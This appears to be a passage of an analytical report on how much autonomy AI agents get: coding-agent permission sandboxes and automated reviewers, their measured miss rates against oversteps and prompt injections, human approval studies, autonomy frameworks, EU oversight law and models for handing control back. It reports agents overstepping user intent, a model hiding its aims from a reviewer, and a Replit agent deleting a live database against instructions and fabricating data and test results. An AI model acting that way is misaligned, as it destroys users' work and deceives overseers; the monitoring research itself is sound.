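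The blackout setting also helps only with blackouts. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after vehicles stopped in flooded streets. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Telling vehicles to cross flooded streets without asking would be dangerous, since the water's depth varies from street to street and headquarters may not know it.

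## How autonomy is set in deployed agents

Waymo's blackout setting changed which decisions its vehicles could make without asking. Companies that sell AI coding agents must also decide, for every command an agent proposes, whether it can run the command without asking, and they have published unusually detailed accounts of how they decide.

### One action, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and some are stored on a server the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's log of real incidents and explains how the current system would handle it.

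The agent can delete the branches only if it can reach the server. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, works by default in a sandbox, an area the operating system seals off from the rest of the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project, and network access is off. Codex would therefore have to ask for permission before it could reach the server.

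Claude Code next checks whether it can allow the action without a review. It always allows the agent to read and search files, because that changes nothing. Users can add their own rules, such as one allowing a program that tidies code layout. It also allows edits to the project's files, since programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions. Deleting branches on a shared server fits none of these exceptions.

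The command therefore goes to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks each remaining action before it runs. It would block this one because the request was vague, the deletion would be hard to undo, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task, without waiting for a person. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user. If a script is running the agent with no user to ask, the process ends.

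In the delegation models' terms, permissions are discretion limits, and passing doubtful actions to someone else is selective delegation. In the grocery example, head office can set a good cap on a manager's orders because it knows she wants too much stock. But the makers of coding agents don't know in which direction their software will err, so they instead restrict the kinds of action it can take and the files and servers it can reach.

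Claude Code also escalates actions that could do damage, however confident the agent is, whereas the fact-checking experiment sent people the cases on which the AI was unsure. This helps after a sudden change, because an agent that hasn't noticed the change will still have its riskiest commands checked. But the rules can go out of date too. If a team allows all commands on a database that holds test data, the rule will keep letting them through after real customers start using the database.

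*Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's network policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

The grocery chain could build a similar sequence. Its agent might be allowed to order from approved suppliers but not to sign contracts. Changes of up to 10 crates would need no review, larger ones would go to an automated reviewer, and a manager would step in after repeated refusals. The chain can cancel an order only until the supplier's deadline, so an order placed just before the deadline needs a stricter check than one of the same size placed the night before.

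### What automated reviewers see

An agent trained to finish tasks has an incentive to describe its actions as harmless, much as a manager who wants more stock has an incentive to exaggerate demand. Anthropic therefore shows its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. It also withholds the results of those commands, which keeps out most prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file to hijack the agent). When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

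Under this restriction, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that proposes to cancel a particular job on a shared computer looked up the job's number or made it up.

Cursor, which sells a programming tool with a built-in agent, gives its reviewer more information. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that the reviewer can open project files before it decides, because whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains. They also ran the same cases repeatedly, and when the reviewer's decisions on a case were inconsistent, for example six allowed and four blocked, they usually found that their instructions to it were unclear.

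#### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders only what the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Anthropic's reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented data leaks missed |
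|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true share of oversteps missed could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

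Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common oversteps are. If one action in 1,000 is an overstep, 10,000 actions would include about 10. The quick check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 oversteps on average. With both stages, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 oversteps on average. Adding the second stage would therefore avoid about 800 needless blocks but let one more overstep through.

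If changed conditions made oversteps ten times as common, the second stage would avoid about as many needless blocks as before but let ten more oversteps through. A reviewer tuned in ordinary conditions may therefore be too lenient when conditions change. Even in ordinary conditions, about five out of six blocks in this example would be mistakes. That is tolerable only because most blocks make the agent try again instead of interrupting a person.

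#### OpenAI's and Cursor's figures

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer in April 2026. It replaces the person who approves requests to leave the sandbox, but the sandbox's limits stay the same (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 required approval, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

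In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's intentions. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but 90.2% when the tests also included attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these extra misses were not serious. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

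Cursor's figures are also the company's own. Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Some large customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Cursor's 4% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1%, because each company sends a different selection of actions for review.

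Automated review eases the shortage of reviewers' time because a company can run more copies of the software when requests surge. But copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. And if a change led to many more refusals, many agents would reach the limit of three refusals in a row at about the same time, and people would still face a queue.

### How human approval compares

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests for permission. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Such rates could simply mean that most commands are safe. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

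To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. The command would never run, whatever the tester decided.

Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

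The paid testers added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. People found many of the model's errors in the fact-checking experiment, but they had studied each statement, while the paid testers seem mostly to have approved commands without studying them.

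The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and programmers with their own files at stake might look more carefully. The experiment also compared only how often the testers and the automated system caught dangerous commands, not how often they refused harmless ones. Anthropic sells the system that performed better. The company had earlier conceded that the system is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval requests, but he pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

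Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose between the two systems and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

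An agent's own resistance to prompt injections can matter more than automated review. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each. Against three Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without automated review and none succeeded with it, so the reviewer had little left to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

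Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### How much autonomy people grant

Before these changes, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people gave its agents. It used two sets of data. One covered Claude Code sessions, which show what the agent and the user did from start to finish but come from a single product used mostly for software. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions.

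New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

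#### More freedom and more interruptions

These two trends are compatible because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who has switched approvals off can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in.

The switch probably explains only part of the rise from 5% to 9%. For it to explain all of the rise, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with approvals off and 1% with approvals on, assuming all sessions had the same number of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, or notice problems sooner. The study compares people with different amounts of experience, so those who gave up early affect only the figures for new users.

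More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The study doesn't show what share of harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is consistent with the off-switch game, in which an agent should defer to people more when it is less certain. The evidence would be stronger if the study had shown that the agent asked at the right moments, but Anthropic says it can't confirm this. Most of the questions were also about the work itself. In 35% of cases the agent offered a choice between approaches, while in 11% it asked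 for approval before acting.

#### Human involvement and irreversible actions

In the wider sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit because Anthropic's checks found that its method sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it indicated no human involvement. A customer's staff might review an agent's work later, though, which Anthropic wouldn't see.

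Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people seem to check individual actions least in the work where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. It is based on individual actions, but a series of reversible steps may still lead to an irreversible result. Nearly half of the calls came from software development, where people can test work before releasing it and restore earlier versions. The irreversible share could be very different for agents that order food or pay suppliers.

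Claude made these classifications because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. The company compared the results with internal data where it could. But a model that fails to identify an action as irreversible when taking it may make the same mistake when classifying it. Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real use from tests, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest actions in the sample were tests.

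Later figures suggest that many people avoid approvals. Anthropic reported that by August, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. The February study didn't report this figure for all users, so the two sets of results don't establish a trend.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic's February study concludes that AI models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is that the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so users were apparently allowing existing models to do more.

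The length of the median turn, by contrast, hardly changed from about 45 seconds. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model can finish the same work in a shorter turn.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The five hours are the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, and Anthropic cautions that the figure isn't directly comparable with the 45-minute turn.

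METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, in tests where mistakes have no real consequences. In the off-switch example, where a bad order lost as much as a good one gained, an agent that is right half the time would add nothing by acting without asking. So people may have good reason to give a model much less freedom than this estimate suggests.

Anthropic's internal data provide better support. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product were improving at the same time, so the data don't show that staff could have intervened less in August without harm. To test the claim, a company would have to randomly assign an agent different amounts of freedom on similar tasks and compare the results, including any damage.

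### Frameworks for assigning autonomy

Product makers mostly set an agent's autonomy by considering individual actions. Several published frameworks offer more general rules, but they disagree about which factors should count.

#### Risk and ambiguity

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), sorts business decisions by risk (how much damage a wrong decision would do) and ambiguity (how far the data leave the answer open). It draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents.

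| Type of decision | Example at One NZ | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity, low risk | Choosing which customers to include in a marketing campaign | AI, while a person watches for patterns |
| Low ambiguity, high risk | Upgrading a customer's plan | AI within strict limits, while people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity, low risk | Thinking of ideas for a campaign | AI makes suggestions and people choose |
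| High ambiguity, high risk | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People, using the AI's analysis |

In this scheme, people take the lead when a decision is both risky and ambiguous, so high risk alone doesn't rule out automation. One NZ lets agents act for customers because it can state clear limits, such as never getting a price wrong.

Volatility can move a decision from one row of the matrix to another, although it isn't one of the two dimensions. Ordering milk is a low-ambiguity decision while past sales predict demand. After a new supermarket opens nearby, the same data support several different answers, but the chain may still classify the decision as routine. Larger local shocks needn't increase ambiguity if the agent's data explain them. The matrix would be more useful in unstable conditions if it indicated when to reclassify a decision. It is also based on interviews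 and examples, without a comparison of companies that did and didn't follow it.

#### Trust, reversibility and changing conditions

Tomašev and colleagues address volatility more explicitly in their framework. They recommend against fixed plans for long or uncertain tasks, because a supplier's system may fail, costs may jump or the instructions may change. When a task goes wrong, the system can reassign it automatically if its effects are reversible, but should stop it or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

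They also propose linking permissions to an agent's reputation. For low-stakes work, a well-regarded agent would have standing permissions, while a less trusted one would face limits such as a maximum transaction value. For high-stakes work, even a trusted agent would have access only for the duration of a task and would sometimes need a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of its work to another agent would grant only the permissions needed for that part.

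Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A record earned only in stable conditions has the same weakness, even if the agent didn't choose its tasks. They also propose revoking an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly falls, but by then the agent will already have made the mistakes that damaged it.

Another of their criteria is how easily someone can check the result. They would break a task into smaller parts until someone could verify the result of each part, and only then delegate. That suits code, which people can test, better than a grocery order, because nobody knows whether the order was right until customers have shopped.

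#### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels, from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it, and the developer decides which applies. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who devised the levels, argue that a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before each step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. Codex lets users adjust the two separately. The sandbox limits what the agent can do, and the approval settings determine when it must ask.

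They suggest low levels of autonomy for high-stakes work that requires expertise, for unreliable agents, and for users who want to learn by doing some of the work themselves. They don't consider volatility, because they hold the agent's environment constant to show that autonomy can vary even when the environment doesn't. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* builds on these levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones, but the five levels don't indicate when to move from one to another.

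Anthropic's data suggest that an agent's level of autonomy depends on more than the developer's choice. Claude Code's developers set a default, but experienced users switched off approvals about twice as often as new users, and the agent limited its own autonomy by asking questions. A single agent can also be at several levels at once, so a level is easier to assign to a type of action than to a whole agent. With automated review, for example, a Claude Code user only observes edits to the project's files but becomes an approver after repeated refusals.

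| Framework | Reasons for more autonomy | Reasons for less | Role of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and ambiguity matrix | Data settle the answer, errors cost little | Several reasonable answers, costly errors | None directly, though it can make a decision more ambiguous |
| Intelligent delegation | Good reputation, results that are easy to check and reverse | Critical or irreversible tasks | Plans, permissions and human involvement change with conditions |
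| Five autonomy levels | Developer's choice, reliable agent | High stakes, unreliable agent, user wants to learn | None, since the environment is constant |

### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

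The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and stop the system in a safe state. Under the Act, the system's design should help overseers stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on AI. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

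Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

Neither duty applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that orders groceries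 would probably not be high-risk, but one that screened the chain's job applicants probably would be.

Except in biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve decisions before they take effect. Anthropic argues that regulators should avoid such a requirement, because it would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment with paid testers supports the point about safety. An automated reviewer could probably be part of a system's safeguards under Article 14, but it couldn't replace human overseers, because the article requires oversight by "natural persons".

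The article sets no minimum number of overseers and no maximum response time, so regulators and courts would have to decide whether a company as short of staff in a surge as Waymo was still had effective oversight. Companies also need to think in advance about what a safe state would be. If the grocery chain stopped its ordering agent without a replacement, the shops would receive nothing. Falling back on the standing order would be safe only while demand stayed close to it.

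## Moving authority between humans and AI agents over time

When a chain stops its ordering agent, someone has to place the orders instead, and someone must later decide whether to restart the agent. Most of the delegation models covered so far assign a decision only once. This causes problems when demand or the agent's reliability changes, because the assignment stays in force after the reasons for it have gone. But moving the decision back and forth also has drawbacks.

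### The cost of a handover

A manager who takes over ordering from an agent needs to know what is already on the lorry, which products the agent has been running down, and why last Tuesday's order was so large. Until she has caught up, she may order worse than the agent would. Catching up takes longest for a manager who has stopped keeping track of the orders, which delegation encourages.

The earlier example of selective delegation left out the cost of switching. The agent's orders cost the chain 7.6 on a good day and 22.2 on a bad one, while the manager's cost 14 on any day, including her time. Suppose it costs a further 20 each time the manager takes over and later hands back control, and that head office can tell which days are bad. The table covers 100 days, 20 of them bad.

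| Arrangement | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| Manager always orders | 14.0 |
| Agent always orders | 10.5 |
| Manager takes over for one spell of 20 bad days | 9.1 |
| Manager takes over for five spells of 4 bad days | 9.9 |
| Manager takes over for ten spells of 2 bad days | 10.9 |
| Manager takes over for 20 separate bad days | 12.9 |

Taking over saves 8.2 on each bad day, so a bad spell has to last more than 2.4 days to cover the cost of the handover. The grouping of bad days therefore matters as much as their number. The chain should leave this agent in charge throughout if bad days are scattered at random, but the manager should step in on the first bad day if one usually leads to several more.

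### Errors that lead to more errors

An AI agent's errors may well cluster, because the agent works from its own earlier output. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test edits the wrong file, and the misleading result of that edit makes its next diagnosis worse. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and models when a person should step in.

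They distinguish action errors, in which the agent attempts something invalid, from state errors, in which it makes a false claim about the project. In one real session they examined, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that part of the project's setup was missing, even though it had already inspected the file containing it.

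The model is a Hawkes process. Some errors arise on their own, and each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. Suppose an agent makes 0.1 background errors an hour and each error triggers 0.6 more on average. Those trigger 0.36 more, then 0.216, and so on, so each background error leads to 2.5 errors in total, counting itself. The long-run rate is

0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 errors an hour.

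If a person's checking cuts the average number of further errors each error triggers from 0.6 to 0.3, and background errors continue at 0.1 an hour, the total error rate falls from 0.25 an hour to 0.1/0.7, or 0.14. Checking is worth more when each error triggers more errors. At 0.9 triggered errors, the total rate is 1 an hour, and halving the 0.9 lowers it to 0.18. At 1 or above, errors keep multiplying until somebody intervenes.

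A better AI model might instead reduce the background errors. Halving those halves the overall error rate. Halving the average number of further errors that each error triggers cuts the overall rate by more than half only if that average was above two-thirds to begin with.

The risk at any moment also depends on how recent the errors are. If an error's influence halves every hour, an agent that made errors at 1, 2 and 3 pm has an error rate of 0.83 an hour just after the third. If it makes no more errors, the rate falls to 0.46 by 4 pm and 0.19 by 6 pm.

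With a person checking, the rate at 4 pm would be only 0.28. Head office should not conclude from this that the agent is ready to work alone, because the rate would return to 0.46 as soon as the checking stopped. The decision to hand back authority depends on how the agent would perform unchecked, which nobody can observe while a person is checking it.

#### Evidence from agents' records

Yan and colleagues tested whether an agent's earlier errors help to predict later ones. They compared two statistical models with the same background information, such as how long the session had been running, but included the history of errors in only one. They scored both models on sessions not used to fit either one, using log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened.

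Error history improved predictions of when errors would happen in 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors. It raised the prediction score by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), or about 0.19 per error, equivalent to a 21% higher likelihood for each one. Another test used 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals. It counted only technical failures, such as calling a tool that does not exist, which occurred in 270 of 9,017 decisions. Error history raised the score there by 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

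The gains are modest, and the evidence from coding is thin. Of the 78 sessions, 49 had no errors and 21 had one, so one error could follow another in only eight. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the gains were smaller and their 95% intervals included zero. The researchers then moved 52 sessions from the training data to the test data and refitted the models. They call the whole analysis exploratory and their error labels provisional.

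Clustering also doesn't show that one error causes the next. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a hard task can produce several errors even if none leads to another. If one error does cause the next, a person can take over, stop the sequence, and then return the task to the agent, but if the task is too hard for the agent, it will struggle again as soon as it gets the task back.

Yan and colleagues cite an experiment that gives more direct evidence of cause. Researchers inserted mistakes into a language model's earlier steps, and the model became less accurate on later ones. The effect appeared in models of different sizes but not in the tested versions that reason before answering, so it may be weaker in agents built on reasoning models.

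Earlier errors can also be a warning of later ones, even if they don't cause them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the database was unrecoverable. It had already fabricated data and test results. Taking back control after the fabrications might have prevented the deletion, though strict permissions would have been a more dependable safeguard.

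### Deciding when to take over

The control model in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* has two modes. In AI mode, the agent acts alone with only a slight automatic safeguard. In human mode, a person chooses the actions with the AI's help and decides how much effort to spend on checking. More checking reduces triggered errors, but its cost rises with the square of the effort. In the simulation, human mode has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, compared with 1.5 for AI mode, and each switch costs 0.2.

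The supervisor controls how urgently to switch but not the exact moment. If she sets a rate of ν, the switch takes 1/ν units of time on average, and greater urgency costs more. For a supervisor who knows everything about the project, the best rate is

ν = (gain from switching − 0.2)/0.3,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 4. If the other mode is better by 0.2 or less, she leaves control where it is. A gain of 0.5 gives a rate of 1, so the switch takes one unit of time on average. With a gain of 1.4 or more, it takes a quarter of a unit.

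The fee therefore creates a range in which whoever has control should keep it, even though the other side would do slightly better. Without that range, control would switch with every small change in the estimates. The grocery chain could apply this by setting one threshold for taking orders away from the agent and a stricter one for giving them back. The model does not cover emergencies, which Yan and colleagues say may need an immediate override.

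#### Simulated results

The researchers trained a controller with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The controller receives the agent's errors but not the true error rates. They tested it on 4,096 simulated projects for each starting mode. The score is the project's total value minus the costs and risks. All the scores are negative, so only the differences between them matter.

| Who has control | AI in charge at the start | Person in charge at the start |
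|---|---|---|
| Always the AI | −98.1 | – |
| Always a person | – | −96.0 |
| Controller that counts errors but has no record of their timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Controller with a record of when errors happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best result with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The controller with the full record closed 93% of the gap between permanent AI control and the approximate best result, and 75% of the gap between permanent human control and that result.

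However, a controller that started with a person in charge and had no information about the timing of errors did worse than leaving the person in charge. Yan and colleagues tried eight learning methods, and only one beat permanent human control, though some of the others may have needed more training. Even so, an organisation that moves authority by a poor rule could end up worse off than one that never moves it.

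The researchers then varied the conditions and trained a new controller for each.

| Change to the simulation | Share of time with a person in charge, if the AI starts | Share of time with a person in charge, if a person starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 58% |
| Errors trigger half as many others | 1% | 5% |
| Errors trigger one and a half times as many others | 74% | 98% |
| Human mode's fixed cost is 25% lower | 76% | 100% |
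| Human mode's fixed cost is 25% higher | 14% | 19% |
| Each switch costs twice as much | 43% | 82% |

When transferring control costs more, the human or AI agent that starts with it tends to keep it. A firm with expensive handovers should therefore think harder about who gets control initially, since changing this later will seldom be worthwhile.

When the cost of human time rises by 25%, the average number of errors per project rises from 5.4 to 6.2 if the AI starts. In each case, about 4.8 are background errors that checking cannot prevent in this model, so the number of triggered errors more than doubles, from about 0.6 to 1.4. If a busy week makes people's time more valuable, a controller that weighs costs in this way will leave more to the agent that week.

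A low error count can also mislead. When the AI starts in control, the average count falls from 5.6 in the mildest setting to 5.1 in the most severe, where errors trigger further errors most strongly, because the controller gives people control for much more of the time. Someone who looked only at the counts would wrongly conclude that the agent was safest in the most severe setting, where leaving it alone was most dangerous.

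#### What the simulation assumes

All of these control results come from a synthetic environment, so they show what follows from the model's assumptions but not how much a real firm would gain. The tests on real records cover only prediction, so they give no evidence of whether a person's checking would reduce the number of triggered errors, or by how much.

The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly. If half of the errors that an error triggers happen before anyone notices it, halving the rest lowers the 0.6 in the earlier example only to 0.45. The long-run rate is then 0.18, compared with 0.14 if people notice at once. The most damaging errors may take longest to find, because a false claim about the state of a project can look exactly like a true one.

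The simulated person also works at full effectiveness as soon as she takes over. The handover fee is about a ninth of the extra fixed cost of having a person in charge for one unit of time. If a real handover costs more than that, or the person makes mistakes at first, the case for frequent switching is weaker than the results suggest.

### Sharing a decision by weight

Authority does not have to pass entirely from one side to the other. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, has the organisation carry out a mix of two recommendations:

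action = α × AI's proposal + (1 − α) × reference.

The reference comes from a process that the organisation has already validated, such as a standard ordering formula. The weight α ranges from 0, where the chain follows the formula, to 1, where it delegates fully to the agent. If the agent proposes 12 extra crates, the formula proposes 2 and α is 0.3, the chain orders 5 extra.

The earlier correction, which multiplied a poor estimate by 0.45, is a special case in which the reference is the standing order. A more accurate reference should get more weight. Suppose the formula's estimate has an error variance of 10, the agent's has 4, and the errors are unrelated. The best weight on the agent is then 10/(10 + 4), or 0.71. If a change in conditions raises the agent's error variance to 40, the best weight falls to 0.2, which gives the combined estimate an error variance of 8. If the weight stays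 at 0.71, that variance is 21.2, more than twice that of the formula alone.

This arrangement makes a handover easier because a formula that runs every day can take over without catching up. However, mixing works only when the options can be averaged, as two order quantities can, which rules out decisions such as whether to delete a file. Dixon assumes that any mix of two permitted actions is also permitted, which would not hold even for orders if the supplier sold only full pallets.

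#### How the weight changes

Dixon chooses the weight by balancing the expected return against several penalties. These cover the risk of the action, its distance from the reference, the cost of intervening, and the danger of giving the AI authority when the organisation is unsure about conditions. He measures that danger with "Belief-at-Risk", which is

uncertainty × (1 + instability) × expected loss.

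Uncertainty runs from 0, when the organisation is sure which conditions it faces, to 1, when all the possibilities seem equally likely. Instability measures how much the organisation's beliefs have changed since the previous decision.

Suppose the chain has long estimated a 10% chance of disrupted demand, and expects a loss of 20 if demand is disrupted and 2 if it is normal. Belief-at-Risk is then 0.47 × 1 × 3.8 = 1.8. If the estimated chance jumps to 40%, Belief-at-Risk rises to 0.97 × 1.31 × 9.2 = 11.7. This makes the penalty on the agent's authority more than six times as large, so the agent's weight will tend to fall.

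This measure is better at detecting a change than at describing the conditions that follow. Once the chain assigns 99% probability to disruption and its beliefs have settled, Belief-at-Risk drops to 1.6, lower than in normal times, because almost no uncertainty remains. The penalty for risky actions might still restrain the agent. Dixon also says other risk measures could replace this one.

#### Stated confidence and evidence

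The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on the weight the AI receives. In a replay of historical market data, Dixon changed only the stated confidence, and the average weight stayed at 0.76. When he held stated confidence fixed and improved the quality of the AI's evidence and recommendations, the average weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76.

The weight didn't change because stated confidence alone does not enter the controller's calculations. This is still useful, because an agent can't gain authority just by sounding sure. The fact-checking experiment did use an AI's confidence, but only after researchers had calibrated it against known answers, which made it evidence of reliability.

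An overconfident agent could still influence the controller through the probabilities it assigns to different conditions, which the controller uses to update the organisation's beliefs. If the chain's initial estimate of the chance of disruption is 10%, an agent that puts it at 70% moves the chain's estimate to 21%, and one that puts it at 95% moves the estimate to 68%. Whoever runs such a system would therefore need to check the calibration of the AI's forecasts, even if they ignore its stated confidence.

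#### When adaptive control is worth the trouble

Dixon compared the adaptive controller with five simpler rules in simulated markets. One of them, Bayesian shrinkage, quickly pulls decisions back towards the reference. It did best when the AI's quality stayed poor, scoring −0.0016 against −0.0022 for adaptive control, so an organisation doesn't need a complex controller to disregard an AI that is always bad.

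Adaptive control did best in the other three cases, and a rule modelled on American bank regulators' guidance on the risks of using models came second in each. Adaptive control scored 0.048 against 0.039 with a fragile AI, 0.056 against 0.008 with an improving AI, and 0.047 against −0.004 with a high-quality AI.

The scoring favours adaptive control, though, because it rewards and penalises much the same things the controller is designed to balance. On investment performance alone, adaptive control had an average rank of 3.0 among the six rules. It tied with a simple rule based on the AI's confidence, a signal the adaptive controller is designed not to follow.

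A separate set of simulations shows what caution costs. The table gives average annual growth over 500 runs for each type of AI.

| Type of AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

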